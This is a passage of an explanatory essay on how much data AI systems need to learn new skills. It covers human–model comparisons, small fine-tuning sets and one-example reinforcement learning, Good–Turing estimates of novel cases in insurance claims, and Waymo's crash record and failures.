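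Knoche attributes only part of the gap to priors. Text has been cheap, so companies have had more reason to add new text than to learn as much as possible from each page. The brain also probably learns by imagining the results of actions, which current language models do little of. And the network that steers a car has to fit on a small onboard computer, so its makers compensate with more data. He thinks familiar techniques could close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computing on each example.

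Patel wrote that even counting 16 years of physical experience, a teenager learning to drive uses at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so this would imply at least 93 million hours of driving data. Patel does not say how he arrived at the ratio.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes answers the priors explanation without relying on such a count. He accepts that comparing a person's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair. But he says no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of practice in a real car. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the car companies did.

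Knoche concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, though he doubts they will be very exotic. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing program that learns to play games, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is about 17,500 hours, far more than a learner driver practices but less than a teenager has spent awake. The program would also need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computers. Nobody has run the experiment, so his estimate does not refute Byrnes, but it offers another explanation for why no such car exists, that the computing would cost too much.

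### Giving people and models the same task

If the priors explanation is right, a model with broad knowledge from pretraining should pick up a new task about as quickly as a person does. Patel thinks models fail this test when companies train them in new skills, since an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In-context learning allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give a person and a model the same few examples.

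In the *number game*, a player sees one or more numbers and judges which others between 1 and 100 belong to the same set. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people's answers with those of OpenAI's o1-mini. After seeing only the number 10, people thought the set might also include nearby numbers or numbers that shared a rule with 10, such as multiples of 5. The model mostly accepted only 10, and it needed several examples to generalise as people did. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised even less well.

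Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini's answers resembled those of a learner that ignores its prior and picks whichever set makes the examples most likely. Given only the number 10, such a learner picks the set containing only 10. That answer isn't exactly wrong, so the experiment measures resemblance to people more than skill. The models tested were also well behind the best available when the study appeared in December 2025.

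*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, March 2026) separated learning from deciding what to learn. Players had to discover the recipes for six potions by trying ingredients in different orders. They chose which potion to attempt on each of 144 turns, then took a surprise test on all six. The 175 human players got 40% of their attempts right while learning and 64% on the test. GPT-5 did better than people while learning, but its score dropped sharply on the test because it had kept repeating recipes it already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on the test.

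GPT-5 therefore lacked examples partly because it did not look for them. The researchers had set it to use minimal reasoning, and asking it to think step by step reduced the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, did poorly throughout, although it improved a great deal when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviewed recent research on reasoning and planning and concluded that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising. In an experiment in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), people often needed only one good video to learn an opening in a game, and they answered more questions correctly than the AI agent. However, the human sample was too small to support a general estimate.

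*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap between models and people. Thirty-two people played simple grid games in a brain scanner and had to work out what each coloured object did. Eight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families received the same information as text. DeepSeek V4-Pro took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Two reinforcement-learning programs that learned the games from scratch needed orders of magnitude more steps. A program with hand-written assumptions about objects and their interactions also came fairly close to people, as the priors explanation would predict.

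The match is only partial. The models' instructions included general hints about how such games work. Times to a first win also leave out levels that a player never won. People won 75% of their levels, compared with 65% for the best model and 11% for the smallest. After winning a level once, people typically won it again in 32 steps, while the models took between 45 and 88. Some models replayed their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

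Pretraining might have covered games like these, so *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 new text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players had five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest five. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table gives scores on a common scale, averaged over the games. Claude Code is a program that lets a model use tools and keep notes.

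| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still reached the highest scores, but this is a demanding standard because it takes the best of more than 20 students in each game. The average for the whole group cannot be higher than the average for its top five, so Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored higher than the average student. On games designed to make prior knowledge useless or misleading, the strongest models of October 2026 learned at least as well as a typical college student.

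The best students did improve faster, by about 7 points per attempt compared with 5 or 6 for those two models. They also varied their strategies more. After a bad attempt, the top three students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI agents. The agents tended to keep using a strategy that partly worked, much as GPT-5 had with its potions.

All of this learning happened in prompts and saved notes, and the record of ten attempts at a game is short. By comparison, at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a trainee claims handler takes in more than 3 million words in their first year at work.

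## How much data does it take to teach a trained model a new job skill?

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to handle marine claims. The pretrained model can already read a policy and write a decent letter, but the insurer needs to know how many worked marine claims it must collect to train it further. Estimates from published experiments range from one example to hundreds of thousands. The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers counted different things, and partly because some of the models had most of the skill before the extra training began.

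### A thousand examples

The case that a small number of examples is enough goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, without reinforcement learning. The model then responded like a helpful assistant, even to complex requests such as planning a trip. *LIMA* proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use.

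However, a model can learn the style without the skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school maths problems, worked much better than training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. Yet when GPT-4o judged the maths answers, it preferred those from the LIMA-trained model, even though many were wrong. An insurer that judged its marine letters by how professional they sounded could make the same mistake.

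Later experiments used tests with definite answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in maths and science, with step-by-step solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem exam for strong American high-school students, the model solved 8 problems before this training and 15 after it. Adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning raised the total to 17.

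Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and his co-authors kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The model still improved a lot, so it probably learned to work through problems at length and picked up little new mathematics.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples and reached 57.1% on the AIME, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as much data. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the 817 examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), LIMO started from the same Qwen model as s1, and Muennighoff and colleagues report that that model scored 26.7% on the 2024 exam with no extra training.

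Both small sets also depended on much larger resources. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, using other models to discard the easy ones. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 from 59,000. Training on all 59,000 worked hardly any better, but training on 1,000 picked at random worked far worse. The worked solutions came largely from models that could already solve such problems. If no model can yet handle marine claims well, people will have to write the solutions for the insurer.

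The model trained on a thousand examples also got half the exam wrong. A model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 72.6%. The two sets differed in more than size, but even with 800 times as many examples, the error rate was 27% instead of 50%, which is still more than most employers would accept.

### One problem and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics on a single problem about how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The model attempted the problem repeatedly, and a program rewarded every attempt that ended in the recorded answer. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead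 gave 75.2%.

The count of one example leaves out repeated attempts. The model made 1,024 attempts at the same problem in each training step and reached its best score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts in total.

The problem also didn't teach the model much mathematics. Before this training, the model could usually reach the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. More than half the time it then answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The training rewarded the recorded answer, 12.8, which is slightly less accurate, but the model still improved on other problems.

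Part of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. When Wang and colleagues gave the untrained model an equation to solve, it repeated the question, printed the word "Highlight" several times and gave no answer. In another run, they removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output more. It still reached 63.4%, with no information about which answers were right. Training on the sail problem did more than produce better-formed answers, but that extra gain was much smaller than the full 38 points.

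Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of including a success. At one in a million, the chance drops to about 0.1%, and nearly every training step has nothing to reward. Wang and his co-authors found a similar effect when they trained a model on a problem that was too hard for it. Its score rose by only 9 points, the smallest gain they reported.

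### Videos and practice fights

The insurer could also add the skill without retraining, by putting a marine claims manual in the prompt. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* describes a system that writes such a manual from tutorial videos. The system writes questions that the model gets wrong without help, then revises the manual to help the model answer more of them. With a manual made from 48 chess videos, GPT-5.2 raised its score from 37.3% to 64.6% on questions about videos the system had not used. Its score did not improve when it could only search the raw subtitles.

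The same method worked on new features of the image editor Photoshop. After 16 videos, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 98.7% on the questions that the system had used to revise the manual, so the manual covered what those videos taught almost perfectly. On questions from other videos about the same features, the model scored only 49.7%, up from 21.2%.

Fu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *System-One RSI*, taught a model to play action games from very little practice. A slower reasoning model wrote the rules of play and chose what the faster model should learn to recognise on screen. In *Zenless Zone Zero*, the faster model won two of five fights before training. After practising on five fights it won all five, and it did so again after another round.

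The first round of training used 922 labelled images from just five fights. The coach also contributed knowledge that a beginner would lack. Fu and colleagues then revised the rules and tested the system against nine other opponents. It won 26 of 39 attempts but never beat three of them, so what it had learned only partly helped against those three.

### Paying experts for examples

AI companies hire thousands of specialists, which suggests that a thousand examples are not always enough. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data, for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The model may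 then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. He puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon.

According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The essay also says data companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourced workers to credentialed experts. Another company, Mechanize, turns real software into reinforcement learning environments.

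One reason to pay a banker for training data is that public data often contains only the finished product. A model may have seen many completed spreadsheets without seeing the order in which someone built one or the mistakes they corrected. Marine claims files have the same gap. They record that the insurer paid £40,000 for a damaged hull, but perhaps not that the handler doubted the captain's story and rang the harbour master.

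This hiring does not prove that models need so many experts. Patel's evidence is mostly job listings, which don't show how many examples it took to reach a given level of skill. Companies may also buy more data than the minimum because they want fewer errors, and the last errors take the most data to remove. Still, they are spending a lot of money on hiring that the small experiments might suggest is unnecessary.

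The expense may not matter much for a common task. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 experts each work 100 hours at $100 an hour to teach a model to handle marine claims. The total is $3 million, which adds 30 cents to each claim if the model handles 10 million of them. Patel makes the same point about AI training in general, arguing that very inefficient training can be worthwhile when a company teaches a skill once and then uses it billions of times. But if the model handles only 3,000 claims, the training costs $1,000 per claim, and a human handler may well be cheaper.

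### Bringing out a skill or creating one

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation that could reconcile the two sets of evidence. They argue that a few examples can bring out a complex skill if the model already learned the underlying knowledge in pretraining. The number of examples needed then depends less on how difficult the skill is than on how much of it the model already has. A few examples would not be enough to teach the model knowledge it lacks.

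The sail experiment gives some support to this. Wang and colleagues repeated it on a general-purpose model from Meta's Llama family, with these scores on MATH500:

| Training | Qwen maths model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 40.8% |
| Sail problem only | 74.0% | 45.8% |
| 1,209 problems | 75.2% | 43.2% |

The Llama model gained little from training on either one problem or 1,209. The explanation predicts this if the Qwen model had more mathematical ability for training to bring out. But the Llama model had already been through post-training, so it probably also had fewer unfinished answers to fix. The results in the table aren't enough to separate these two causes.

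Studies of pretraining data support the other half of the explanation, that teaching a model knowledge it lacks takes a lot of data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were much more accurate on questions with many such documents. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues found that, for models that connect images with text, each equal gain in accuracy on a concept required multiplying the number of training examples that contained it.

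Recalling a fact is different from doing a job, but Forethought makes a similar claim about technical concepts. It argues that today's models understand the transformer design because they have seen it in millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, and that the original paper alone would not have been enough. Forethought therefore expects AI systems to struggle with techniques they invent themselves, since nobody will have written tutorials about them. It does not measure how many documents a model needs to learn a concept.

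An easier way to supply a missing fact is to put it in the prompt. Kandpal and his co-authors found that giving a model a relevant document along with the question made it less dependent on what was in its pretraining data. The Photoshop manual worked in much the same way. The insurer may need only a few examples to get a model to use general principles of marine law, because pretraining text discusses them at length. The insurer's own rules about which surveyor to send to which port are probably not in that text, but they may fit in a prompt.

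Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model new skills or only brings out ones it already has. Earlier studies found that a model without RL can solve as many problems as its RL-trained version if each gets enough attempts. This suggests RL mostly makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's answers account for the improvement. They trained a copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The original got 10.0% of its attempts at AIME problems right, and the trained copy got 19.3%. They then had the original write answers while they compared its preferred next token with the copy's. Whenever the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the copy's choice. This raised the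 original's score to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

Some of the borrowed tokens had no apparent mathematical content. The trained copy nearly always began with "Alright", and just forcing the original to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%. The word probably helps because it starts the kind of long, careful answer that the original could already write but seldom did.

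The later tokens are harder to interpret. If a supervisor dictates one word in every 25 of a trainee's letter, including "decline" and "because", the letter may be right even if the trainee didn't know the answer. Similarly, knowing which token to put at a turning point in a proof may be most of the skill. When Zhang and colleagues used the token that the original model rated most likely at those positions, the score reached only 14.7%. So the trained copy had learned to make some choices that the original would not have made, even though the original could continue correctly from them.

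Ye and colleagues' explanation fits most of the evidence, but it is hard to use in advance because nobody can look at a model and list its latent skills. An insurer would have to try a few hundred marine claims and see how well the model performed.

### Does each new skill need less data than the last?

Some optimists think models will need less data for each new skill as they learn more of them. After practising enough different jobs, a model might be able to learn a new one from a few examples, as a person does. This conjecture is called *escape velocity*, after the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth's gravity. If it is right, the expert-data industry could eventually make itself unnecessary, at least for ordinary jobs.

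It matters how quickly the data needed for each new skill falls as a model learns more skills. Suppose the first skill takes 100,000 examples, and each doubling of the number of skills cuts the examples needed for the next by 20%. After about 1,000 skills, the next one still takes about 11,000 examples. If each doubling halves the number instead, the next one takes about 100. Practice on one skill helps with another in both cases, but only in the second does a new skill come to need very little data.

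Several experiments have found that training a model in one subject improved its results in others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen maths problem improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked even better. Wang and colleagues found that training on one geometry problem raised their Qwen model's score on a set of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%.

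But one geometry problem can't teach a model biology. The model must have learned the biology in pretraining, and the practice must have improved something more general, such as the habit of reasoning step by step and finishing the answer. A model needs to learn that habit only once, so the next skill may take as much data as before if the model lacks the knowledge that skill requires, such as how marine insurance works.

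More training can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on all 1,209 maths problems, its score on the school science questions fell to 42.2%, lower than before the training.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that the smallest sets of worked examples have been most effective on larger models. This is also encouraging for the conjecture, because it is what one would expect if models that already know more need less teaching. However, larger models differ in size as well as knowledge, so the result does not show that the benefit came from learning many job skills.

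Forethought expects AI to automate most work eventually, but it thinks what models learn in reinforcement learning still carries over to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, it says, AI companies may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, the job they understand best and can observe most closely.

A direct test of escape velocity would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 job skills, then count how many examples each copy needed to learn a skill that none of them had practised. The experiments on maths and science questions instead train on one or two kinds of exam question and measure the improvement on others. That is very different from learning to handle marine claims after learning to handle motor, home and travel claims.

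## How often does work present a case the data do not cover?

However many claims an insurer collects for training, some later claim will be unlike all of them. The argument's second premise is that judgement-heavy work keeps producing such cases, and it matters a great deal whether they are one claim in ten or one in a million. A statistician can estimate the share from the insurer's existing records, even though those records contain none of these cases.

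### Estimating the chance of something new

The estimate depends on the kinds of case that appear in the records exactly once. If the records hold $n$ cases, and $N_1$ kinds appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next case is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so statisticians call it the *Good–Turing estimate*. The probability it estimates is called the *missing mass*.

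Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims on file, and 300 kinds of claim appear only once. The chance that the next claim is of a new kind is then about 300/10,000, or 3%. If the insurer receives 50 claims a day, it should expect about 1.5 claims of a new kind each day.

This works because 300 of the 10,000 claims are the only ones of their kind. A claim picked at random therefore has a 3% chance of being unlike any of the other 9,999, and the next claim to arrive has nearly the same chance of being new. With figures like these, luck in which claims arrived could make the estimate too high or too low by about 0.4 percentage points.

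These records have a long tail. If they contain 600 kinds of claim, half of those kinds account for only 3% of the claims, while burst pipes alone might account for 20%. A system that handled only the 300 most common kinds would cover at least 97% of the past claims, but it would still encounter unfamiliar claims every day.

More data reduces the missing mass, but how quickly depends on how fast new kinds keep turning up. Suppose the number of kinds grows as the square root of the number of claims. To match the example, it has to be $6\sqrt{n}$, which gives 600 kinds at 10,000 claims. Each extra claim then adds $3/\sqrt{n}$ new kinds on average. That is 3% at 10,000 claims and 0.3% at a million, so a hundred times the data cuts the missing mass only tenfold. Other growth patterns give very different results:

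| Number of kinds grows in proportion to | Chance of a new kind at 10,000 claims | At 1 million claims |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln n$ | 3% | 0.03% |
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 3% | 0.3% |
| $n^{0.8}$ | 3% | 1.2% |

At 50 claims a day and 250 working days a year, the insurer would take about 80 years to collect a million claims. A group of large insurers that pooled their files could do it much sooner.

The argument also concerns kinds of case with too few examples, which come up more often than entirely new ones. By Good's method, the chance that the next case belongs to a kind seen exactly $r$ times is about $(r+1)N_{r+1}/n$, where $N_{r+1}$ is the number of kinds seen $r+1$ times. Under the square-root pattern, adding this up for every $r$ from 0 to 9 gives about 10.6% of claims with fewer than ten precedents, although only 3% would be entirely new.

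### What counts as a kind

All these figures depend on how broadly the insurer defines a kind. Sorting the claims into 20 broad codes would make the estimate zero, while counting every combination of date, address and cost as a kind would make it 100%. A sensible rule is to put two claims in the same kind when the same reasoning settles both. This rule classifies cases by how people describe them, and it can disagree with geometric definitions of extrapolation, which depend on whether a case's measurements fall within the range of earlier ones.

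Experienced claims handlers could apply the rule to a sample of files, and the insurer could check how often they agreed with each other. It could then calculate the estimate from older claims and compare it with how many of the next thousand were new. A hospital or a law firm could do the same with its own records.

An AI system may decide a new kind of case correctly by drawing on its pretraining. If 3% of claims are of a new kind and the system decides two-thirds of them correctly, new kinds cause errors on only 1% of all claims.

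The estimate also assumes that future claims come from the same distribution as past ones. But people buy new products, such as electric bicycles and heat pumps, that fail in ways older files do not describe. If 0.5% of this year's claims involve products that nobody owned when the insurer collected its data, the missing mass cannot fall below 0.5%, however many old claims the insurer adds.

Old records also become less useful as prices, products and laws change. Suppose claims more than five years old are no longer a useful guide. At 50 claims a day, the insurer never has more than 62,500 useful ones. Under the square-root pattern, the chance that the next claim is of a new kind then levels off at about 1.2%, however long the insurer keeps collecting, because old claims go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. This supports the premise that new cases never stop coming, but it doesn't show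 that there will be many of them or that a machine can't deal with them.

Unusual cases also tend to arrive together. After a flood, an insurer may receive a year's worth of odd claims in a week, so an average of 1.5 new kinds of case a day is a poor guide to how many people the insurer needs on hand.

### Driving as a test of the argument

Driving is a good job for testing these claims because its failures are visible and companies have to report them. It also has a very long tail of rare events. Most miles are uneventful, and fatal crashes, which matter most, are extremely rare.

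In 2016, two researchers at the research organisation RAND calculated how much driving it would take to show that a driverless car was at least as safe as a person. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Let $F$ be the chance of a death in any one mile, and let $R = 1-F$ be the chance of getting through a mile without one. The chance of $n$ miles with no deaths is $R^n$. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than people, $n$ has to be large enough that a car exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

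$$R^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, the rule is roughly to divide 3 by the failure rate. For a failure rate of one in a billion miles, that gives about 3 billion miles without a failure.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it is enough only if no deaths occur. If one death occurs, Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect records raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before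 release.

This calculation estimates the miles needed to prove that a car is safe, which are easy to confuse with the miles it needs to learn to drive safely. A car might be safer than human drivers after ten million miles, but nobody could yet show that from deaths alone. People learn to avoid fatal crashes without having any. The benchmark rate is one death per 92 million miles, and hardly anyone drives even one million in a lifetime.

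### The crash record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its safety pages. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that 50 million of those miles came in the last three months, so the company probably passed 275 million soon afterwards. It used more than 4,000 cars instead of 100, and carried paying passengers while it gathered the evidence.

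Waymo says it has not driven enough to test whether its cars cause fewer fatal crashes than people do, so the milestone does not settle that question. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Whether or not the Waymo car was to blame, the crash counts as fatal in Kalra and Paddock's sense.

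A second problem is that the calculation assumes the car never changes. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the inference requires the system and its pattern of use to stay the same. Waymo has changed its software and moved into new cities, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the cars it runs now.

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare. The first three rows of the table come from Waymo, whose researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the total was 56.7 million miles. The last row comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). All the rates are per million miles.

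| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any crash that people would normally report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The IIHS study is smaller, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, but it is independent and found a very similar reduction in injuries, 81%. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

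The human rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car could beat them without being safer than a careful driver. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its main cities get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Restricting where the cars drive spares them many of the rare situations they would otherwise face.

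Even so, Waymo's safety record is a serious problem for the simplest version of the argument. Its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do in the same areas, even though no two streets ever have exactly the same traffic. The cars can't be relying on a recorded example of each situation, so they must be generalising well enough over most of what they meet.

The record is less informative about rare situations. In Waymo's figures, about half of the injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which are among the most common kinds of crash. A car could drive very badly during an earthquake and its average performance would hardly change, because earthquakes are so rare.

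### Help from people

When a Waymo car cannot interpret an unusual situation with confidence, it can send a request to a person in a call centre, who gives it more information about its surroundings while the software continues to drive. Waymo calls this remote assistance. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo calls these workers "fleet response" agents and that it had more than 2,500 vehicles around the end of 2025. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, Waymo told officials at a hearing covered in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. That is roughly one agent for every 36 cars.

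Waymo says an outside audit found that the cars still count as autonomous by industry standards. They do not meet the stricter definition of full automation, but they save a great deal of labour, since one person now covers 36 cars, doing the part of the driving that the software can't. This fits the weak conclusion, although it leaves little driving for people to do.

The arrangement relies on the cars not all needing help at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each question takes a minute to answer. Seventy people can then answer 4,200 questions an hour, which is enough for 2,500 cars that each ask once an hour. If something makes 800 cars ask every five minutes, they send 9,600 questions an hour, and the queue grows until the problem ends.

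### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping at the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

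The software had dealt with dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat one as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some blocked traffic while they waited. CBS News adds that the mobile network also failed, which cut cars off from the people who were supposed to help them.

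During the San Francisco power outages, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of her cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo stopped taking passengers at 6 p.m. and resumed the next day.

The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. City officials heard of 63 cars stopped in junctions. Even if each car stopped at a different light, there was less than one reported failure for every hundred successes. That was still too many, because a single stopped car could hold up a fire engine.

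The power cut also shows that whether a case counts as new depends on the definition of "kind". Someone who counted junctions would have classed each dark light as a familiar case with a known rule. But hundreds of cars met that case at the same time and shared one queue for help, which was new. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the cars were blocking each other, and suggested that treating each car as independent makes such a jam hard to clear. A Good–Turing estimate also assumes that cases are independent, so a count of past junctions would have given no warning of the jam.

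It is also debatable how much of the failure was due to the learned system. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but regulators had required them to have one. He thought less human involvement would have made them safer. If he is right, the weak point was the human back-up meant to handle rare situations.

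Waymo responded by sending its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for fire and police crews. Every car received the update, whereas what one taxi driver learns in a power cut stays mostly with that driver. However, the update addressed only power cuts, and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's report that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

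### Failures that come back

City-scale disruption happened again within seven months. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, a foreseeable event.

Roadworks have caused more persistent trouble. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing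 traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The earlier fixes apparently did not fully solve the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

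The company says the November construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, and these incidents alone don't establish that the cars do it more often than people. But the incidents show that supplying corrections for a known weakness may not be enough to fix it. Construction zones are common, but the cones, lorries and workers are arranged differently in each one. A system may have many examples of roadworks and still lack the general rule a person would apply, which is roughly to keep out of places where people are working.

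Flooded streets and stopped school buses caused similar problems, and led to a pause in service and another recall. All of these hazards have precedents, so the long tail that troubles driverless cars includes many things people would call ordinary. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that the cars reduce many of the risks of human driving but create others, such as getting in the way of emergency crews. Human drivers seldom cause these new problems, so records of human crashes contain few examples of them.

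### Simulating events that no car has recorded

A company can't wait for 50 real earthquakes, so it also trains and tests its software in simulation. Engineers rebuild a stretch of road as a computer model, often starting from a recorded drive, and let the driving software control one of the vehicles. They can change the scene, for example by making a cyclist appear half a second earlier or by soaking the road. They can also write a scene from scratch for an event that no car has recorded. In an afternoon, they can run thousands of simulations of an event that happens once in 100 million miles of real driving.

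Waymo's researchers reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, who had to react. Speeding and drunk driving are among the leading causes of fatal crashes, so software that obeys the speed limit and cannot be drunk avoids starting some of them without any special skill. The 82% result is better evidence that the software can cope with a dangerous situation someone else has created.

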